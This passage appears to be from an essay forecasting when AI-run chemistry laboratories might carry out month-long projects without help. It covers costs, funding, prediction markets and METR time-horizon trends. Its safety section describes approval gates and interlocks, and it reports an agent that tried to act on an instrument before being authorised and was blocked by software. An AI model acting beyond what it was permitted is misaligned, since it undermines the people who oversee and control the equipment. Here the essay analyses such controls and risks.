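| Review by experts with the raw data | Whether the data support the claim and chemists would want the result | One to three months |
| Publication in a leading journal | Whether an editor and a few reviewers found the work convincing | Six to 16 months |
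| Independent replication | Whether the result holds in another laboratory | Perhaps a year |
| Use by other chemists | Whether the result is worth having in practice | Several years |

The delays for replication and use are rough guesses. Repeating a few reactions might take only a week or two, but another laboratory first has to decide that they are worth repeating. A widely used method can take much longer than a few years to win recognition. Akira Suzuki and Norio Miyaura reported their coupling reaction in 1979, and Suzuki shared a Nobel Prize for this kind of work in 2010. If a forecast is judged by prizes, as in the Nobel Turing Challenge, it could therefore be settled decades after the work was done.

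*Nature* published the A-Lab paper on 29 November 2023, 197 days after receiving it on 16 May. AutoDNA took about 16 months to go from preprint to *Nature*. Palgrave and his colleagues posted the preprint of *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024) on 8 January, only 40 days after the A-Lab paper came out. In this case, motivated experts found serious problems that had got through the journal's review, and they took much less time than the review had.

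A forecasting question therefore needs one deadline for the experiment and a later one for the evidence. If a question required publication by the end of 2027, the journal would have to receive the manuscript by 17 June 2027 at the pace of the A-Lab paper. At AutoDNA's pace, the preprint would have to be out by the end of August 2026. Forecasters would then partly be predicting how quickly journals publish. The delay matters less with Young's deadline of 2040, unless the milestone is reached in the last year or two.

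Relying on publication to settle a question can also give the wrong answer. The *Nature* paper would have been good grounds for saying yes, an autonomous laboratory had made 40 new materials by the end of 2023. More than two years later, the correction reduced the count to 36 and withdrew the claim that the materials were new to science.

Few forecasters would want to wait that long. Instead, a panel of chemists chosen before the run could examine the raw data and have another laboratory repeat a few results at random. Three months might be enough if they started as soon as the run ended. They should write down in advance what result they would pay for, so that being impressed by the machine doesn't lower their standards. They should also test whether a known substance explains the data as well as the claimed one does, a check that A-Lab's critics found missing.

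## Cost, investment and safety approval

Even a customer willing to pay for a result has to choose between an automated laboratory and hiring a chemist. The computational chemist who commented under *Can a neural net do end to end significant chemistry experiments* thought hiring is usually the better choice, because human labor is cheap and people can take up a new technique without a large capital investment.

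### What a machine has to replace

Rough numbers are enough to test the first reason. Suppose a chemist costs her employer $150,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and works 2,000 hours. That is $75 an hour, so the 80 hours of labour in the milestone would cost just $6,000.

Scientific American gives the prices of two automated systems. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley has a $1 million setup for isolating microbes from cattle, which one automation engineer and one microbiologist run. A much larger system that Ginkgo Bioworks supplied to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) cost $47 million. If each lasts five years, and if each of the two staff at the smaller one costs as much as the chemist, the break-even points are:

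| | $1 million setup | $47 million system |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost per year | $200,000 | $9.4 million |
| Staff cost per year | $300,000 | Not included |
| Chemists' hours it must replace per year | About 6,700 | About 125,000 |
| Equivalent in full-time chemists | 3.3 | 63 |
| Equivalent in 80-hour projects | 83 | 1,567 |

The smaller setup looks affordable for a laboratory with plenty of similar work. PNNL estimates in *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) that its battery-materials robot, Big Kahuna, lets researchers do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand. But a machine that does the work of five chemists while running replaces only 1.25 if it is idle three-quarters of the time, as the flow-chemistry platform was in Óptima's campaign.

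The second reason, flexibility, is harder to answer. Suppose a project needs its product filtered, washed and dried. A chemist can do this with a funnel, while a machine for it costs $100,000. Even if the machine eliminated all the labour in a $6,000 project, it would take 17 such projects to recover its price. A laboratory that handles one family of chemistry might run that many in a few months, but one that accepts any request might use the machine only twice a year. The commenter's argument is therefore much stronger against the strict reading than against the middle one.

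New techniques also take labour to set up. According to PNNL, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out how Big Kahuna should perform a single experiment. If both spend half their time on this for two weeks, together they work 80 hours before the robot starts. PNNL built AutoLabs, its protocol-writing agent, to shorten this stage. Language models may therefore reduce the cost of programming a new technique long before equipment prices fall.

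Laboratories can avoid buying some equipment by sharing, adapting or renting it. Liverpool's mobile robots used instruments that human chemists could still use, and early on the A-Lab team attached a fake finger to a machine so that a robot could start it. Ginkgo rents out its automation as a cloud laboratory, which spreads the price of a machine over many customers, and gives each customer a cost estimate before they commit.

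The comparison with wages also assumes that customers want the same thing from the machine as from the chemist, though some mainly want speed. Gerbrand Ceder's A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and he thinks people who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. In its own case study, Lila Sciences claims that its system developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort.

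Other customers want data for training AI. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT who now runs Periodic Labs, argues that published experiments omit crucial details and almost never include failures. An experienced chemist saves money by skipping reactions she expects to fail, but a company training a model may want to run some of those reactions and record the results.

### Who is paying, and what already runs

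Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025) reports that Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind, launched Periodic Labs on 30 September 2025 with $300 million. The company then had only a makeshift facility in San Francisco, according to ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* (2025), and planned a permanent one in Menlo Park, where researchers would organise and guide the robots' experiments.

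*Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the company's lead investor, a16z, describes laboratories where robots mix and heat powders to look for new superconductors, magnets and heat shields. Periodic Labs deliberately started with easy work. Maini's *Periodic Labs* (2026) reports that Cubuk compared the dexterity required to that of the coffee-making robots in airports.

The Menlo Park laboratory now exists. Fedus recalls in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) that soon after a small laboratory started running, his scientists said they couldn't make sense of so much data without help. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained partly on this data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, the task that A-Lab struggled with. Periodic says Neon beats OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but the company wrote the benchmark and nobody else has confirmed the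 scores. Periodic was reportedly negotiating for another $500 million in March, but on 21 September Maini's profile still listed only the original $300 million, along with 64 employees.

Lila Sciences has raised more, about $550 million by late 2025. In December 2026 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $100 million on Lila's robotic laboratories, according to Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*. The work will cover cooling for data centres, lower-carbon fuels, coatings for packaging, and flaws in materials for quantum computers. At the wage assumed above, $100 million would pay 667 chemists for a year, so Amazon evidently doesn't regard hiring chemists as the obvious choice. But $100 million is the maximum, and Amazon may spend less. Lila is also still moving into a larger facility, and Amazon's cloud version of the technology isn't due until the second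 half of 2027.

A smaller company, Radical AI, has raised $55 million and reportedly another $60 million. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that the company's laboratory can make and test more than 25 alloys a day.

Governments are also funding this work. The US Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, is backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. One part of it is already built, the $47 million system at PNNL, which the energy secretary, Chris Wright, opened in December 2025. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), recommends a national consortium that would join federal facilities with universities and companies, but it provides no funding for one. In Canada, a federal research fund supports the Acceleration Consortium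 in Toronto, where Liu and colleagues tested their LC-MS agent on a real instrument. Google DeepMind has announced an automated laboratory in Britain, which is best counted as a plan until it publishes experiments.

Most of these projects concern materials rather than the organic reactions that drug chemists run. Few of the investors seem to be funding full automation. Andy Perkins of Amazon Web Services calls Amazon's scientists "the concept creators", and Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, sees automation as "an assist".

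The hypothetical coupling laboratory needed three interventions in 28 days. If each took an hour, eliminating them would save $225 in wages. Keeping someone on call every night costs much more, so a company with hundreds of such laboratories would have a good reason to remove the need. A company with one laboratory might settle indefinitely for the lenient reading, which allows a few interventions, because they cost so little.

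### What could go wrong

In any chemistry laboratory, solvent vapour can catch fire, a blocked vessel can build up pressure, and a leak can expose people to something toxic. A chemist who smells solvent or hears a pump straining can stop the work, but an unattended system detects only what its sensors measure. However, an accident in an empty room is less likely to hurt anyone.

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a review that compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, describes possible accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. It calls for more attention to safety as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. If a laboratory is built for one family of reactions, with known ingredients and a maximum temperature, a safety officer can examine it once. But if it meets the strict reading, she can't know in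 advance what the next request will involve.

Misuse is possible even when the equipment works perfectly. Someone who wants to make a dangerous substance needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. A laboratory that carried out any typed request would supply much of the skill and equipment, so its operators have to check who is asking and why. These checks are especially important for laboratories that take orders over the internet.

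An agent can also exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm. If an agent is told to raise a yield and the only limit on temperature is a sentence in its prompt, it may overlook that sentence, as GPT-5.1 overlooked the formula for calculating platinum. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes safety boundaries for AI-driven laboratories, points out that their risks differ from those of ordinary laboratories and of purely digital AI. An agent that controls laboratory equipment can act on a wrong calculation immediately, without a person having to act on it first.

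### How the controls work

An approval gate holds a plan until an authorised person accepts it. In the coupling project, the agent might submit a list of every ingredient, amount and temperature for 96 wells, and the equipment would not start until a chemist approved the list. She could approve each plate separately, or approve limits for the whole campaign and let the agent choose within them.

Software can enforce a restricted reagent list automatically by comparing each requested ingredient with the permitted ones and rejecting anything else. It has to recognise the same substance under different names, since even in SMILES notation ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC. The rules also need to cover combinations, amounts and conditions, because two permitted substances may be unsafe together or at a high temperature.

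An interlock is a physical or electronic mechanism that prevents equipment from operating in an unsafe state. For example, it might cut power to a heater when the temperature passes a set limit or someone opens the enclosure. The interlock should work independently of the software the agent controls, so that a mistaken command can't switch it off.

Liu and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of software controls in use. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, could not send commands directly to the instrument. Each request had to pass checks on the approved limits, the measurement method and whether the instrument was free. During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Most were routine mistakes, such as asking for a well that was already in the queue. In one case, though, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher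 had enabled it to act. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted a request for her to review.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written into the campaign's record without going through the approval step. The researcher wanted this change and it did no harm, but a limit that people can change without approval gives less protection than it appears to.

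The team never had to use the emergency stop, so its performance in a real campaign is unknown. The checks covered only how the instrument was used, so they could stop the agent from overfilling the queue but not from proposing a hazardous reaction. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate agent to assess chemical hazards before anyone approves the limits.

OpenAI relied more on people in the Chan–Lam project. Chemists kept control of the physical equipment and reviewed the experiments, so a harmful plan would have had to get past both them and the model, and the two are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. OpenAI also chose a known type of reaction for making drug-like molecules and used a model that had already gone through relevant evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute. The system was designed to refuse harmful requests.

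### Being able to and being allowed to

These controls complicate the milestone's limit on human help. An approval that changes nothing doesn't count as an intervention, but a stricter forecasting question might disallow any required approval during the run. A system could then plan a month of experiments very well, have a chemist approve every plate unchanged, and still fail to qualify because the laboratory's rules required her approval.

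Approving the limits once, before the run, avoids this problem. This works well for a search among known ingredients, but it conflicts with open-ended planning. If the agent finds halfway through that the boron fragment has decayed and tries to switch to a more stable one, the new fragment may not be on the approved list. The laboratory must either set wide limits from the start, which makes the safety review harder, or have a person extend them during the run. Even in Liu and colleagues' narrow campaign, the original limits lasted only 20 minutes.

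A forecaster should therefore estimate two probabilities: that a system will be capable of meeting the middle reading by a certain date, and that, if it is, a laboratory will have let it run without further approval by then. If she puts these at 70% and 50%, her forecast for the milestone should be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

The second probability, that a capable system will be allowed to do the run, may be fairly high because only one laboratory has to agree. If ten laboratories had a capable system and each independently had a 20% chance of allowing the run, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The chance would be lower if only two or three laboratories had such a system at first, or if they all followed similar safety rules, and both may be the case. A developer can also make permission easier to get by choosing mild chemistry in a well-enclosed machine. Under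 the strict reading, that choice isn't available, so the delay between capability and permission is likely to be longer.

Some fields may never adopt full autonomy. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect laboratories that develop biological manufacturing processes to combine AI decisions with continued human involvement instead of pursuing full autonomy. They cite regulation and safety among the field's particular difficulties, and better AI models wouldn't remove the regulations.

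A laboratory that isn't yet willing to give up control could still measure whether an AI system can work alone. A human reviewer would record her verdict on each plan but stop only dangerous ones. The laboratory would publish how often she would have changed a plan and whether her changes would have improved it. If she stopped nothing in a month and her changes wouldn't have helped, that would be good evidence that the system could have worked without her.

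Young's own question is less strict, because it is only whether a neural net "can" do the experiments. The answer could still be yes even if the experiments require a signature.

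## What forecasters have predicted and what the trends imply

Traders on Young's question were already almost certain of a yes on 12 July 2025, when the price on Manifold was 96%. By 18 December it had risen to 98%, but on hardly any trading. On both dates Manifold showed a volume of about 28,000 mana, the site's play money, and a count of 29, which is probably the number of traders. At most about 1,000 mana changed hands in those five months, which is as much as Manifold offers new users to start trading, so one person with a small bet could have moved the price.

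### What a price of 98% can show

Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains that traders' demand for shares sets the price. The price's accuracy therefore depends on traders' incentive to correct it, which is weak here because the question doesn't close until the end of 2039.

Suppose a trader thinks the true chance is 93%. A share that pays 100 mana if the answer is no costs her 2 mana, and she values it at 7. But if she can earn 10% a year on questions that resolve sooner, her 2 mana would grow to about 7.6 (2 × 1.1^14) over the 14 years until this one resolves, so she does slightly better by leaving the wrong price alone. She could sell early if other traders came to agree with her, but there are so few of them that she might wait years.

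Waiting is even less attractive for someone who buys yes at 98 mana, since a payout of 100 would earn her only 2% over 14 years. She presumably expects Young to resolve the question early, perhaps because, like CodeandSolder, she thinks existing machines already meet his criteria. If so, the price partly reflects how traders expect Young to interpret his own question.

This makes it hard to tell from the 98% how likely any particular achievement is. A trader might be 90% sure that Young would accept the lenient reading, which allows people to correct plans and repair faults, and 99.5% sure that a laboratory will meet it before 2040. Even if she gives the middle reading only an 85% chance of being met by then, her total is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.85, or about 98%.

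Traders have had trouble with vague wording in Young's questions before. Another of his Manifold questions, *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem*, had a deadline at the end of 2025 and stood at 38% in April 2025. One trader bet 1,000 mana on no, then called it a "super ambiguous market" and admitted to having no idea how significant the breakthrough had to be.

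On the page for *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That is impressive for a forecast near 50%, but when the forecast is 98%, an error of 4 points could mean that the true chance of a no is 6% instead of 2%. Questions that close in 2039 also can't have contributed much to Manifold's record.

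The price also gives no date, so estimating one requires an assumption about how the chance of success changes from year to year. If it were the same every year, a 98% chance of success before 2040 would mean a 24% chance each year and an even chance of success by the middle of 2028. If the true figure were 93% instead of 98%, the even chance would come in August 2029. But a constant yearly chance is unrealistic because the systems are improving. If the yearly chance started near zero and rose in a straight line, the 98% figure would imply an even chance by late 2031. So even someone who trusts the price completely can't use it to choose between 2028 and 2031.

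### Forecasts of related events

Few published forecasts are about laboratories that do their own experiments, so we have to see what can be learned from the neighbouring ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science. The questions closest to chemistry were about scientific papers and drug sales.

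The experts expected the share of "AI-engaged" papers in physics, materials science and medicine to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. A paper could count as AI-engaged even if a chemist ran every reaction by hand and used machine learning to analyse the spectra. The measure also relies on abstracts, so it could fall while the use of AI rises. Some forecasters gave low numbers because they expected researchers to stop mentioning AI in abstracts once everybody used it.

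Experts and superforecasters predicted what share of the sales of recently approved US medicines would come from drugs that AI discovered. The experts' median was 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040, while superforecasters gave 45% for 2040. Drug sales lag far behind laboratory discoveries. A drug invented by an autonomous laboratory in 2028 would probably still be in clinical trials in the early 2030s, so the low figure for 2030 isn't evidence that such laboratories won't exist by then.

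The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, made a more relevant prediction in 2025, that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery end to end within a year. *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, also from State of AI Report, sets out what would have counted. People could choose the broad domain and provide physical access, but the AI had to supply the central idea and drive the work from hypothesis to paper. Optimising a benchmark defined by people would not be enough.

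This standard is stricter than the milestone because it requires a discovery on a question the AI chose, whereas a chemist's employer usually chooses the question. But it is also looser, because the AI only has to drive "experimental design or execution", so people could have done all the benchwork.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction "Partial", citing discoveries reported by Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist, but no broad agreement that these were significant. A chemistry forecast that leaves "significant" undefined could easily get the same grade. None of the nine new forecasts for 2027 is about a physical laboratory. The nearest is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, which would be useful in a long experimental campaign.

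The forecasting record in State of AI Report (2026) is a reason for caution about predicted dates, including any for multi-week autonomous chemistry experiments. The report grades 69 of its own past forecasts, counting 33 as full hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. It finds that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. For example, a 2023 forecast that some group would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year was a miss, but it came true later.

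The Nobel Turing Challenge sets a much harder goal with a much later date. Hiroaki Kitano, the Japanese scientist who proposed it, invited researchers to build an AI that could do Nobel-worthy research autonomously by 2050, The Jakarta Post (2024) reports. The AI has to oversee the whole project, from generating the hypothesis to analysing the data, according to Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025). Kitano set 2050 as a target and didn't attach a probability to it.

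Ross King, who built Adam and Eve and helps to organise the challenge, is almost certain that AI will get that far. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "the question is if it will take 50 years or 10". Counting from 2025, that means between 2035 and 2075. A laboratory could do commercially valuable chemistry decades before it made a prize-worthy discovery, so even 2075 is compatible with reaching the milestone soon. An AI that won a prize would not necessarily have reached the milestone, because it might have won for theoretical work, or by directing human experimenters, without controlling any laboratory equipment.

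Some forecasting questions about automated chemistry don't involve AI. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a protein of at least 400 amino acids…* (2025), forecasters gave a 21% chance that somebody would make and verify a protein of that length by automated chemical synthesis by the end of 2030. The record was 164 amino acids. The difficulty is mostly chemical, because some chains fail each time the synthesiser adds an amino acid. If 99.5% succeed each time, 44% of the chains reach 164 amino acids, but only 14% reach 400. A machine following a script could make such a protein, and the answer could stay no even if an AI ran excellent chemistry projects for years. The question was also unscored, so the forecasters had less reason to be careful.

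Another forecast is closer in substance but covers a single company. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated the chance that a venture called Discovery Loop would produce a breakthrough by the end of 2028. The breakthrough would need physical validation, plus peer review or a consensus of independent experts. FutureSearch put the chance at 16% if the company announced by mid-2027 that it was focusing on materials, chemistry or scientific tools. Much of that comes from a selection effect, since a company is more likely to make such an announcement when it already has promising results. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a breakthrough if a random AI company were told to take up chemistry.

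| Forecast | Needs a physical experiment? | Needs AI to control the equipment? | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young's chemistry question | Yes | Yes | 98% before 2040 |
| LEAP's AI-engaged papers | No | No | About 30% of papers in 2030 |
| LEAP's drug sales | Yes, including clinical trials | No | 25% of sales in 2040 |
| State of AI Report's discovery | Not clearly | No | Predicted for 2026, graded "Partial" |
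| King on Nobel-worthy AI | Not necessarily | No | "Almost certain", in 10 to 50 years |
| RAND's long protein | Yes | No | 21% by the end of 2030 |
| FutureSearch on Discovery Loop | Yes | No | 16% by the end of 2028, if it focuses on science |

Only Young's question requires AI to control the equipment. Averaging its forecast with the others would make no sense, because they are probabilities of different events.

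Asking only the experts won't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts made in 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and specialists in the relevant fields did about equally well overall.

### Desk work before benchwork

Several of these forecasts become easier to reconcile if AI learns to do desk work long before it can run a laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, makes this case by extending trends in computing power and test scores. It concludes that desk-based research will flourish while experiments lag, and that by 2030 the physical parts of research will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts.

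Developers can train a model on software or mathematics entirely on a computer, where checking an answer may take seconds. In biology, Epoch expects models to answer difficult questions about laboratory protocols by 2030, but somebody still has to carry the protocols out. Better predictions should reduce the hours each project needs in the laboratory, though Epoch is uncertain how many experiments they will make unnecessary.

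Epoch left laboratory robots out of its detailed analysis because they were harder to analyse and less clearly a matter of AI. It expected progress in desk work to create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks, but treated efforts to remove them as outside its scope. *AI in 2030* is therefore good evidence that progress in desk work will come before progress in laboratory work, but poor evidence of how long the gap will be.

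Connor Coley's "execution gap" describes the same problem from a chemist's perspective. Coley writes that "physical experiments remain the final arbiter", however well software ranks candidate molecules. Better software could even lengthen the queue of molecules waiting to be made, if it proposes good ones faster than anyone can make them.

Some impressions of rapid progress also come mainly from work done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said in Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (2026) that AI had gone from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague. His example of the colleague was Claude Code, a programming tool.

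*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will work like a remote employee who can go away for weeks and complete a large project independently. It gives a 75% chance that by the end of 2033 a team of robots will build a house without any human intervention, from reading the plans to installing the utilities. Like a multi-week chemistry experiment, building a house is a long physical project in which the AI has to notice and correct its own mistakes. Ren and Khoja expect very fast progress, yet their date for the house is about six years later than their date for the remote work.

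Jason Kelly of Ginkgo Bioworks told Scientific American that automation in his laboratory is roughly where Waymo's self-driving cars were five years earlier, in about 2021. Waymo was then already carrying passengers without a driver, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and it has since expanded to more cities. If laboratories progressed at the same rate, they would reach a stage comparable to Waymo's today in about 2031.

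The comparison suits the middle reading quite well, because a car that drives itself only in certain cities resembles a laboratory that handles one family of chemistry. But Kelly sells laboratory automation, and self-driving cars could practice more than a laboratory can. Waymo's cars drove about 1.45 million miles in California alone in 2019, according to the State of AI Report, and the technology was still largely experimental then. A laboratory running one month-long project at a time completes 12 a year.

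Meeting the milestone on the strict reading could take much longer. *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin* argues that science needs so many unusual tools that a complete AI scientist may be impossible until a robot with human-level dexterity can build them. On that view, autonomous laboratories are "fancy optimizer loops", useful for raising yields but closer to engineering than science. Chemists are often paid to do that kind of engineering, so the argument counts more against calling the machine a scientist than against the milestone itself.

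### How far the software trend reaches

Planning is the only part of the milestone with something like a trend line. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

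The milestone's 80 hours of labour is five times the first figure and about 26 times the second. The number of doublings needed is therefore:

log₂(80 ÷ 16) = 2.3

log₂(80 ÷ 3.1) = 4.7

Estimates of the doubling time vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, though METR corrected its method in March and some recent horizons fell by up to 20%. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, so counting from then gives:

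| Doubling time | 80 hours at 50% success | 80 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2026 | May 2027 |
| 4 months (50%) or 4.2 months (80%) | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 196 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |

The middle row comes to about 9 months for 50% success and 20 months for 80%. The first and last rows each use one assumed doubling rate for both horizons.

Forecasters on the LEAP panel expected much slower progress than this. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. On the 4.2-month trend, a model would reach it by about September 2026. The panel's shorter-term answers suggest it was too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached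 3.1 hours while the survey was still running, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

That is a reason to take the trend seriously, but one fast result can't show that the trend will continue for almost five more doublings. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The December 2026 date is for tasks five times that long, so METR's existing tests couldn't confirm it.

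The exact date on which a model crosses 50% may matter less than it seems. METR fits a curve in which the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A curve of that type through both of Mythos Preview's figures is:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 16)^0.845)

Here t is the task's length in hours. At 80 hours, P is about 20%. If the curve is accurate at that length, Mythos Preview could already have completed about one in five software projects of the required length in March 2026. Young asks only whether a neural net can do the experiments, so a success rate well below 50% might be enough. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 67%. A software developer can run all five at once and test which one works, but a laboratory needs five sets of equipment or five times as long, and enough starting material for every attempt.

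### Why the trend dates only the planning

Even if these dates are correct, they apply to long software projects. METR's tasks involve no physical work, so equipment doesn't clog and chemicals don't evaporate or degrade, and a model can often find a mistake by running its program again. But when GPT-5.1 miscalculated the platinum in the Liverpool experiment, it got no error message. The robot dispensed the wrong amounts as requested, and the vials still gave plausible results.

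The 80-hour target also overstates the planning in an 80-hour chemistry project, because much of a chemist's time goes into benchwork, which an automated laboratory does separately. The four Liverpool researchers spent 34.65 hours planning their 160 experiments. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to 34.65 hours takes only 1.1 doublings, or four to five months at the recent pace. On this basis, models might have reached that horizon by August 2026.

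So the trend could be too pessimistic, because a chemistry project may need less planning than the table assumes, but also too optimistic, because the feedback that guides the planning is slower and less reliable. Nobody seems to have tested one series of models on chemistry projects of increasing length, so the size of the feedback's effect is unknown.

Handling and reliability have no such trend line. A useful one would record how long successive laboratories ran before a person had to intervene, on projects of comparable difficulty. Few laboratories publish their faults, so we can't tell whether that time doubles every four months or every four years. There is some reason to expect slower progress than in software, because a developer can test a new agent on thousands of short tasks overnight, while testing whether a laboratory can run for a month takes a month. If engineers need ten such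 runs to find the rare faults, one laboratory will take most of a year, even if an AI fixes each fault immediately.

### Combining planning, handling, reliability and permission

The milestone requires an AI that can plan the project, machines that can handle the materials, a system that can keep running without repairs, and a laboratory willing to let it run. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these four is valid only if they are independent. In that case, if each had an 80% chance of being in place by the end of 2030, the chance of having all four would be 0.8^4, or 41%.

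This is correct only if the four are independent, and they aren't. A better model helps with planning, but it also writes instrument code, diagnoses faults and learns which reactions the equipment handles badly. Investors who see good results from one part may pay for the others. Suppose there is an even chance of a fast world, where each of the four has a 95% chance, and a slow world, where each has 65%. Each still has an 80% chance on average. But the chance of all four is now:

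0.5 × 0.95^4 + 0.5 × 0.65^4 = 50%

The probability of reaching the milestone would be 80% if the same cause controlled all four completely, and 20% if their failures overlapped as little as possible. We therefore can't tell from the four separate estimates whether the milestone is likely until we know how the four depend on one another.

Some of the dependence could lower the estimate. A model that can plan any chemistry project can also plan dangerous ones, so a laboratory may require more approvals for the models that plan best than for weaker ones.

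Dividing the problem into more parts doesn't solve this. A pessimist could split reliability into pumps, grippers, sensors and software, give each a 90% chance, and reduce the total by a third just by making a longer list. Dates have the same problem. If the median date for each of the four were the end of 2029, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them would be ready by then would be only 0.5^4, or about 6%, so 2029 would be too early as a median forecast for the milestone.

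The better method is to estimate four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it: that planning will be adequate by the deadline, that machines will be able to handle the materials, that the system will run for several weeks without repairs, and that a laboratory will permit it.

For the middle reading by the end of 2029, a forecaster might answer 90%, 90%, 60% and 80%. She could justify the first from METR's trend, and the second from existing machines that handle a single family of reactions well. She has much less evidence for the third, while the fourth benefits from the developers' freedom to choose mild chemistry. Her forecast would be:

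0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 39%

These numbers are illustrative, and reasonable people could choose others, but they show which evidence would change the forecast most. If a new model made the forecaster certain about planning, her forecast would rise only to 43%. If several laboratories published logs of month-long runs that needed no repair, and she raised reliability to 90%, it would rise to 58%. The same logs might also change her estimate for permission, because safety officers would read them too.

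All four conditions also have to hold in the same laboratory. Nobody has yet shown a laboratory that combines the planning of the Chan–Lam project with the reliability of AutoDNA, so a forecaster can't use those two results to count both conditions as met.
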